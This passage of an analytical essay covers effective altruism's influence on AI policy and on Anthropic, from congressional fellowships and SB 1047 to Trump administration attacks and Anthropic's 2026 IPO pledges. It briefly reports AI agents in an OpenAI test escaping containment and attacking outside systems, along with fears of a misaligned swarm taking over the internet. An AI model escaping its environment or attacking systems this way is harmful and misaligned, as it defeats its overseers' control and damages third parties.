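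Open Philanthropy answered that it did not promote particular policies through Horizon and did not choose the fellows. Even if both statements are true, the critics have a point, because a funder chooses what kind of fellowship exists. Bordelon's sources repeated the displacement claim, fearing that Congress would spend its time on speculative dangers and neglect existing ones, such as facial recognition software that misidentifies Black people. His report is good evidence of access, but he did not identify a bill on present harms that failed because of a fellow.

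Effective altruists were also not the only ones doing this. Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were funding AI fellows in Congress through an older scientific programme.

Grants to think tanks influence policy more slowly. They pay for researchers to study a subject, and officials who need an expert call those researchers. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND, a large research organisation with long-standing ties to the military, $5.5 million for work on advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a prominent effective altruist, could spend both grants at his discretion. That September he also became a trustee of the body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors.

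In April, RAND's Jeff Alstott had emailed several people a detailed plan for the government to license advanced AI systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. The public might reasonably want to know who is advising Congress on a plan to restrict a whole industry, even though researchers often circulate drafts privately.

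Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that licences would protect the leading companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that licensing rules would hit the richest companies hardest, and several experts disputed this. Raji's worry seems justified for paperwork costs, which large companies can absorb more easily. But small companies would not have to follow a rule that applied only to the most expensive models.

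Congress never passed the licensing plan. The clearest federal result was President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Politico reported that RAND had helped draft it. The order also had long passages on discrimination and workers' rights, which is some evidence against the claim that concern about AI catastrophe displaced attention to other harms. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

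### The OpenAI board crisis

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 had put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. Another director, Tasha McCauley, was a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. On November 17, 2023, Toner, McCauley and two other directors dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them.

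Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

There is little evidence that effective altruism caused Altman's dismissal, though many commentators blamed it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had brought many of the complaints about Altman to the other directors, and he was not known as an effective altruist. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, but the new board had commissioned that review.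 Beliefs about AI risk may still have mattered, because a director who thinks that AI could kill everyone is probably less willing to tolerate a chief executive she can't trust.

The grant bought a board seat with a vote, but the episode also showed that staff and investors could undo the board's decision in less than a week.

### SB 1047

California came closest to passing the kind of law the movement's researchers wanted. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the idea, helped with the text and organised support. The bill's sponsors included Encode, a youth group that campaigns on AI, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

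The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and protect employees who reported dangers. The attorney general could have sued if a developer's negligence led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the sponsors, argued that a lack of public trust was holding the industry back and that common-sense safety standards would help people get the best from AI.

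The economist Will Rinehart had about a dozen meetings with supporters of such rules and described them in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (Rinehart 2024). He thought the bill probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and was surprised that only one of the people he met knew of the problem. He saw two cultures, one in Washington where people think about AI in terms of law and another in San Francisco where they think about it in terms of risk.

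Rinehart's account of how the supporters came to fear AI is useful because he wants faster progress and does not share their fears. Nearly everyone told him much the same story. They had worked on or near AI, seen how quickly it was improving, learned about existential risk and decided that they wanted guardrails. This fits the theory that people worry because they are close to the technology. But most AI engineers saw the same progress, and the movement's blogs and fellowships might have influenced the supporters when they "learned about" existential risk.

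Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied against the bill, which would have put safety rules in state law and applied only to models costing over $100 million. Their opposition counts against the theory that the fear of catastrophe is mainly a way for large companies to keep out small ones, since companies with that aim should have welcomed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size rather than by the risk of their uses. A year later he signed a narrower bill of Wiener's, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

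### The money on each side

In 2023, Meta alone spent about $19 million on federal lobbying, more than Open Philanthropy's two grants to RAND combined. A dozen fellows at, say, $100,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year. Critics who read about a billionaire's network in Washington could easily, but wrongly, think it outspent everyone else.

These figures are not quite comparable. Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and tax, while the grants paid for research over several years. OpenAI reported spending only about $260,000 on lobbying in 2023. The movement may well have been one of the largest spenders in Washington that year on advanced AI policy specifically, mainly because hardly anyone else had started spending on it.

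In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI rules. It raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set aside about $65 million more, mostly for state elections.

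On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. By then, industry opponents of regulation had raised or promised more than nine times that amount, though Public First had other donors and both sides were still raising money for the midterm elections. Anthropic, itself an AI company, was the safety side's largest known donor. Technology fortunes largely funded both sides of the fight over regulation by 2026, and fellowships were a small part of it.

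### How the movement became a political target

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and a former colleague of Thiel's at PayPal, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would hurt its smaller competitors. He also called organisations linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with the administration on most AI policy.

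Thiel had turned against the people he once funded. In lectures in San Francisco that autumn, he cited Yudkowsky as an example of the sort of person who might be the Antichrist, because Yudkowsky wants to stop a technology.

Not all Republicans shared this view. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although Sacks and much of the industry had wanted the ban.

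The quarrel with Anthropic escalated in early 2026. The Pentagon was using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on classified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused any restrictions. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which could stop military contractors from working with it. By September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

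Nolan and Forlini report that Hegseth blamed effective altruism and accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Yet neither of Anthropic's conditions has much to do with extinction. The company, whose founders worried about catastrophe, had lost government business partly over surveillance, a present harm that Gebru's side of the field has warned about for years.

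The courts disagreed. In August 2026, a federal judge in California called the measures illegal and baseless, according to PBS News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The judge found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

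### September 2026

The events of that September began with an accident in July, when a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A week after the companies disclosed this, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research.

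On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", as Gazetteer SF's *What should we make of the AI doomsday campaign?* (2026) recounts. The post spread widely, and Coxon soon gave television interviews. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning.

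Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents had shown what a swarm pursuing the wrong goal might do. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly misaligned, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
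2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea to varying degrees. Others noticed that the second step would require the government to relax antitrust law, so that competitors could legally agree to do less. Gazetteer SF compared this to a cartel. Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argued that nobody should trust Amodei with so much power.

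Trump refused the next day. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also blamed the warnings on "negative forces" (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On September 14, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (quoted in Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). The same day, he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax".

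His main argument was about China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes an administration that sees AI as a contest between two powers and wants as few rules as possible, and a Congress too divided to pass its own. The argument has some force, because a slowdown that only America observed could let China take the lead. Amodei and the signatories of the July statement knew this, so they asked for international coordination. Trump could have answered that China would cheat, but he avoided the question by calling the danger a hoax.

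The Pentagon's technology office then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. On September 16, it followed with a picture of Trump raising his fist over the Pentagon, captioned "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Mathur (2026) begins *P(doom)*, an article in a London student newspaper, with this image. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the posts were part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

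A memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. This is a hostile summary of views many members do hold. They count a foreigner's welfare equally with a fellow citizen's, some work on the suffering of farmed shrimp, and longtermists give great weight to future people. Most would object to the word "over", since counting someone equally doesn't mean putting them first.

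The memo is less accurate in placing Amodei at the foundation of the movement. He had advised Open Philanthropy, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, but he founded none of the movement's early organisations. He has said he is not a member, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she does not identify with the term. These denials appear to be true, but they are weak evidence about influence, since a person can reject a label and still have spent fifteen years among the people who use it.

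### The charge of coordination

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case that the September warnings were a campaign. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to use the July accident, the employees' statement and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

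Public records support some of this. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the employees' statement. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. He also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Steven Adler, who also leads Guidelight, donated to a political committee funded mostly by Public First, and therefore indirectly by Anthropic. Encode's supporters include Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

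So people with ties to the movement, and with some of its money, helped organise the statement. The organisers were open about this part, crediting both non-profits on the statement's website.

Wang's other links are weaker. He notes that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview. He connects Adler to the movement through a past job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder he calls an effective altruist. The institute is better known for advocating faster technological progress. Adler had also worked on safety at OpenAI for several years, which is a more obvious reason for him to worry about OpenAI's agents.

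Wang also finds it suspicious that two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the accident, and that Anthropic ranks among the largest sources of donations to both. The Republican, Jay Obernolte, was amending an existing bill. Companies cannot give directly to federal candidates, so such rankings add up donations from employees and company committees. They may show that Anthropic's people like these politicians, but not that anyone planned the timing.

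He also misdescribes the statement as a call for the government to slow AI down. The signatories asked for the tools to do so and said that the world "may need the option to buy time", so someone who opposes a slowdown today could sign the statement.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who once directed research at the Singularity Institute and wants to build AGI, made a similar charge about Coxon. Coxon had feared AGI before he joined either company, and Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that he was not a programmer frightened by his own work. Goertzel thinks an organised network helped Coxon publicise his resignation. Coxon had written that it was "not a marketing stunt", and even Goertzel considers his fear sincere.

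If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon's testimony is less striking, because what he saw inside the companies confirmed a fear he already had. That history does not make the fear insincere. By Goertzel's own account, Coxon left two months before his shares were due to vest, and a person who gives up a large sum to say something is unlikely to be saying it for money. His resignation therefore counts against the version of the origin claim that stresses money, but not the version that stresses friends.

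The word "coordinated" can mean either ordinary campaigning or a secret plan. People who agreed with one another set up organisations, raised money, wrote a statement and were ready when an accident strengthened their case. Unions, chambers of commerce and Leading the Future do the same. Showing that there was a secret plan would require evidence of concealment, and Alstott's 2023 email is better evidence of that than anything in Wang's account of 2026.

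The plan's supposed members also disagree in public about what they want. Coxon attacked Anthropic by name. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect superhuman AI soon, replied that stopping AI research as soon as possible was the best course. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that safety would take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China. A campaign can survive such disagreements, but people who cannot agree on whether to pause or continue AI development are not following a single plan.

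In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, where Calvin by then worked. It wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing OpenAI, was behind them. Calvin said that Musk had not funded Encode and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics.

### Opposite conclusions from the same facts

Left-wing writers cite many of the same facts as the White House memo, including Bankman-Fried's crimes, the billionaires' grants and the ties between Anthropic and the movement's funders. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, replies to Trump that the movement has far worse faults than its fear of AI. Naked Capitalism argued in 2023 that investors were spreading panic to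 keep AI in the hands of large companies.

On the right, the administration accuses the movement of sabotaging the same companies. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan newsletter dossier.today, describes Humans First, a campaign against uncontrolled AI, as a left-wing front for censorship built with the movement's money. But Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known conservative broadcasters in America, signed the campaign's founding document. Even if the movement did fund the campaign, that is a poor explanation for why they agree with it.

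The movement cannot be both a tool of the AI industry and a plot to cripple it, at least not on the same issue. The companies' behaviour is better evidence than the grant records. Most of the large companies fought SB 1047, and in 2026 several of their leaders supported a slowdown that would include an exemption from antitrust law. This fits the left's suspicion that the movement serves the industry better in 2026 than in 2024. Karpf concludes from this that governments should regulate Amodei's industry rather than let it regulate itself. Michael, who also distrusts Amodei, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and his department continued to oppose limits.

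## Anthropic's wealth and the movement's ties to the industry, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic is the main reason people on the left suspect effective altruism of serving the AI industry. The movement's donors supplied most of Anthropic's early money, and many of the company's first employees came from the movement. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its founders and staff have promised a large part of their stock to charity. People who fear advanced AI could soon depend on a company that builds it for much of their funding.

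### The founders and their first investors

The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought they took safety too lightly. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Altman.

Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top". If it builds AI carefully and still makes money, its competitors should have to compete on safety too. Rivals have little reason to copy a company that customers ignore, so the strategy can work only if Anthropic stays near the front, which requires people who fear powerful AI to build some of the most powerful systems.

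Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and Moskovitz also invested. Bankman-Fried's FTX bought roughly 8% of the company, a stake its bankruptcy estate sold in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amazon has since committed up to $33 billion, nearly 50 times the $704 million that Anthropic had raised by the end of 2022. The movement's money therefore mattered most early on, when Anthropic had a safety team but no product.

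Some of Anthropic's founders were interested in choosing charities carefully before effective altruism had a name. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charities did the most good. In 2010, Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell about his own giving. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), a former White House official found a line in the post saying that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death", and listed it among the company's "insane beliefs". Anyone who chooses between a charity that mostly saves small children and one that mostly saves adults has to make some such comparison, even if it sounds cold.

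Anthropic now distances itself from the movement's name but still uses much of its language. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, gives the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". At the listing, Amodei spoke of an "obsession with safety and public benefit", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Amodei denies that he belongs to the movement, and the White House's hostility gives him a commercial reason to do so.

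The philosopher Kathleen Stock thinks being an effective altruist "probably helps" at Anthropic. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) repeats a former employee's story that an interviewer asked him whether he would give two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes without knowing whether the job depended on it. This is one man's memory, but it suggests the company may once have selected for the movement's ideals. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) divides the newly rich staff into open effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight" and the merely curious. Almost anyone could fit one of these categories. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and nobody has published how many of them belong to the movement.

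### From the funder to the company

Several people have moved to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and then left for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, to keep working on AI risk (Open Philanthropy, *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). He joined Anthropic in early 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is one of seven founders who each hold about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the offering price of $83, her stake was worth about $20 billion, and she has pledged to give away 80% of it.

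In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains his move at length and describes his nearly seven years at the funder, where he came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants. The team summed up these beliefs as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". It wanted its reasoning to be something that a thoughtful person with no trust in Open Philanthropy could follow and correct, much as outsiders can check GiveWell's work on malaria nets.

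At Anthropic, he would help design Claude's character and the written principles that guide it. He thought he might do more for safety inside a leading company than anywhere else, though he was unsure. He also believed AI carried a substantial risk of catastrophe and supported efforts to restrain its development. These views are consistent, because somebody would decide how Claude behaves whether or not he took the job, and he might do it better than whoever took it instead.

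Carlsmith's pay is harder to defend. He accepted shares in Anthropic and planned to live in a way that would let him comfortably leave the company or see the shares lose value, but he acknowledged an "ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on LessWrong asked why someone who evaluates Claude's character should stand to lose a fortune if he concludes that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith's plan means he doesn't need the money, but he could still dislike losing it.

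### What the founders and staff have promised

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, a record. It raised another $26 billion in a private sale. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the charitable promises into three, which together come to almost $250 billion at the offering price.

| | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients | When money can move |
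|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder | Most shares locked up for as long as a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable |
| Employees' gifts and the company's match | About $66 billion | Each employee | Mostly from spring 2027 |

Anthropic's founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, and the 80% they have pledged to give away is worth $112 billion at $83 a share. In October, those same pledged shares were worth about $79 billion at the latest private price, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The pledge's value rose by $33 billion in less than a month.

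It is also the least certain of the three. Anthropic told investors that the pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder could keep everything without breaking a contract and would risk only their reputation. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to act with more urgency. Amodei has a strong public reason to keep his word, because he wrote in January 2026 that people should worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

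The Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If the baseline is the offering price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic owns the fund outright and set it up as a limited liability company instead of a charity so it can choose between donations and direct payments to groups of people. It promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. But the fund has no duty to pay out a share of its assets each year, while an American private foundation must generally pay out about 5%.

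These gifts need not weaken the founders' control. A company they own together holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each founder can stay in that company after giving away 98% of their shares. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, a commentator who fears an AI catastrophe, thinks the trust's members look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

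Charities that receive Anthropic stock gain very little say in how the company is run. Anthropic matches employees' gifts with a class of stock that normally has no vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, also found two irrevocable agreements that let Amodei vote charitable shareholders' shares. A charity could therefore own much of Anthropic and have no power to slow it down.

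### How a matched gift becomes a charity's budget

About half of the employees take part in the matching scheme. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee gives, and one for every share from a newer employee. If an employee gives *g* shares and the company adds *m* for each, the total is

shares for charity = *g* × (1 + *m*)

If an early employee gives 10,000 shares, charity therefore receives 40,000, while the same gift from a recent recruit yields 20,000. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the company would add about $53 billion, or 2.3 shares for each one given. About two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate to produce that average. People who joined early, when more of the staff came from the movement, thus decide where most of the money goes.

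Suppose the early employee's gift goes to a small research charity, which plans to sell 10,000 shares a year for four years and spend the proceeds.

| Share price | Annual budget | Value of all 40,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| $97.17 (close on the first day, November 19) | $971,700 | $3.89 million |
| $87.64 (close on November 23) | $876,400 | $3.51 million |
| $83.00 (offering price) | $830,000 | $3.32 million |
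| $41.50 (half the offering price) | $415,000 | $1.66 million |

Between November 19 and November 23, two trading days later, the charity would have lost about $95,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher. If the price fell to half the offering price, the charity would have to sell about 23,400 shares a year to keep its original budget, and it would run out of shares in less than two years.

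Selling everything immediately would remove the risk, but most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing. Many gifts will also go first to donor-advised funds, accounts in which a gift counts immediately for tax purposes but the donor recommends grants from it later, with no annual minimum. A charity would be unwise to hire permanent staff in the hope of a grant that has not yet arrived.

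The company contributes 30,000 of the 40,000 shares in the example, so other shareholders pay for the match. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense for this giving.

### The conflict of interest

Suppose the research charity wants a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones with little human help. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If the charity won the ban and Anthropic's share price halved, the charity's budget would halve too. A ban on every company might hurt Anthropic less, but the charity would still be campaigning against its own financial interest. Even honest staff could find other projects easier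 to start.

On the day of the listing, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand such a ban. Coxon, who had resigned in September, was among them. Adler, of Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". He was reporting other people's opinions, and he used to work for a competitor. Still, his criticism is hard to reconcile with the Stanford Review's account, which tied him to Anthropic's money.

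*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published in the magazine AI Frontiers, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, is more worried about philosophy than money. His essay *Suicidal Compassion*, also in AI Frontiers, argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

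Hendrycks's fear has some basis in the arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste". A total utilitarian who thinks machines can be happy, and that the universe could hold more happy machines than happy people, might not mind much if the machines replaced us. Few people accept all of these premises, and even if some employees do, it does not follow that they make the company's decisions. Hendrycks's own organisation has taken money from Open Philanthropy, but he has still attacked the movement's ideas.

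On October 8, 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an essay urging employees who care about safety to quit the leading AI companies. If those employees left, the companies would lose skilled people and some of their respectability, but they would keep building AI with staff who worried less about safety.

That is the main argument for staying, and it depends on how much influence employees have. Anthropic has made some sacrifices. It lost government business over its dispute with the Pentagon, and it committed to letting in outside evaluators. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry joins in. On this evidence, safety-minded employees can win important concessions, but not the one the protesters most want. People can also have influence by leaving. Coxon reached a far larger audience by resigning than he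 had as an employee.

Critics disagree about how frankly Anthropic describes the danger. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, writes that the company devoted more than 90 pages of the filing to warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played it down. The risk section is long, but much of it concerns lawsuits, competitors, suppliers and other ordinary business problems, so Mowshowitz's description is probably more accurate.

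Donors have tried to reduce the conflict by giving up their own profits. In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit, which their spokesperson did not name. The transfer addresses any suspicion of greed, but the conflict remains because the non-profit will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers, as long as it keeps the shares.

Spreading the money among many donors reduces the risk to charities less than it appears to. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. This is sensible advice after FTX, because a charity with 50 donors can better withstand one of them turning out to be a fraud or losing interest. But if all 50 work at Anthropic, a fall in its share price makes them all poorer at once.

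Independent grantmakers offer better protection. An employee can give shares to an organisation that sells them promptly, holds the proceeds in other investments and chooses grants without asking the donor. Anthropic's later fortunes would then not affect the grants. The grantmaker might still hope for another gift, and Cremer's experience with nervous reviewers suggests that people may censor themselves without being asked. A large gift with no prospect of another would avoid most of this problem.

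The new wealth also affects the origin claim. In 2011, the Singularity Institute's staff had little to gain by believing in the danger. Many Anthropic employees now have fortunes that depend on a more specific belief, that AI is dangerous but their company should build it anyway. This gives them a financial reason to doubt the case for stopping, rather than to exaggerate the risk. If the money distorts their judgement, it probably leads them to understate their fear, even to themselves.

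### Where the money may go

The gifts announced so far look much like those of any large company. Anthropic has promised $50 million to a fund for Bay Area non-profits, and the first $500,000 went to recipients such as a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that helps non-profits use AI. At least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Anthropic's political spending in 2026 included $40 million for Public First Action, twice the sum it had announced in February.

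Employees' money is more likely to follow the movement's priorities. At the November 23 price, their gifts and the match were worth about $70 billion. If donors gave away 5% of that each year, they would give $3.5 billion. Six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave a combined $1.25 billion in 2025, according to *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay in Compact. Even if only a tenth of the new money went to AI safety, the field would receive $350 million a year from it, more than three times what Open Philanthropy gave annually in 2024 and 2025. Philanthropists would again give the field far more than governments do, and a large part of its income would come from one company's shares.

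Charities that work on other problems are also preparing for the windfall, which Dina (2026) had forecast in August in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has arranged a larger supply of phones at about $15 each. Peter Singer told Pollard that this was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, warned that large sums are hard to spend well.

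In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to become available for such work. If this continues, AI fortunes will pay for many malaria nets, the opposite of what the displacement claim implies for the movement's own budget.

Scharpf calls such generosity "moral laundering" and objects that Silicon Valley takes credit for methods that development economists invented. She is right about the methods, though GiveWell has drawn openly on those economists since it began. She is also right that giving money away does not excuse making it recklessly, whatever the charities achieve. But this implies that Anthropic did something wrong only if building its models was reckless, and the size of the donations does not affect whether it was.

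### How the movement changed course

The movement's organisations reconsidered their purpose without waiting for the money. In 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its main focus from advice on a wide range of careers to helping people make AI go well. Its web team still planned to teach the ideas behind effective altruism through its career guide and podcasts. The Centre for Effective Altruism kept its broad remit and set out to make the movement grow again after the decline that followed FTX's collapse.

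Some members thought the narrowing had gone too far. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Its author worried that prominent people and organisations had come to see effective altruism as something that had led them to the right problem and that they no longer needed. They had practical reasons to drop the name, since a political alliance against dangerous AI needs people who have no interest in shrimp welfare or malaria nets. But people who have stopped comparing problems will find it harder to notice if AI is no longer the most important one.

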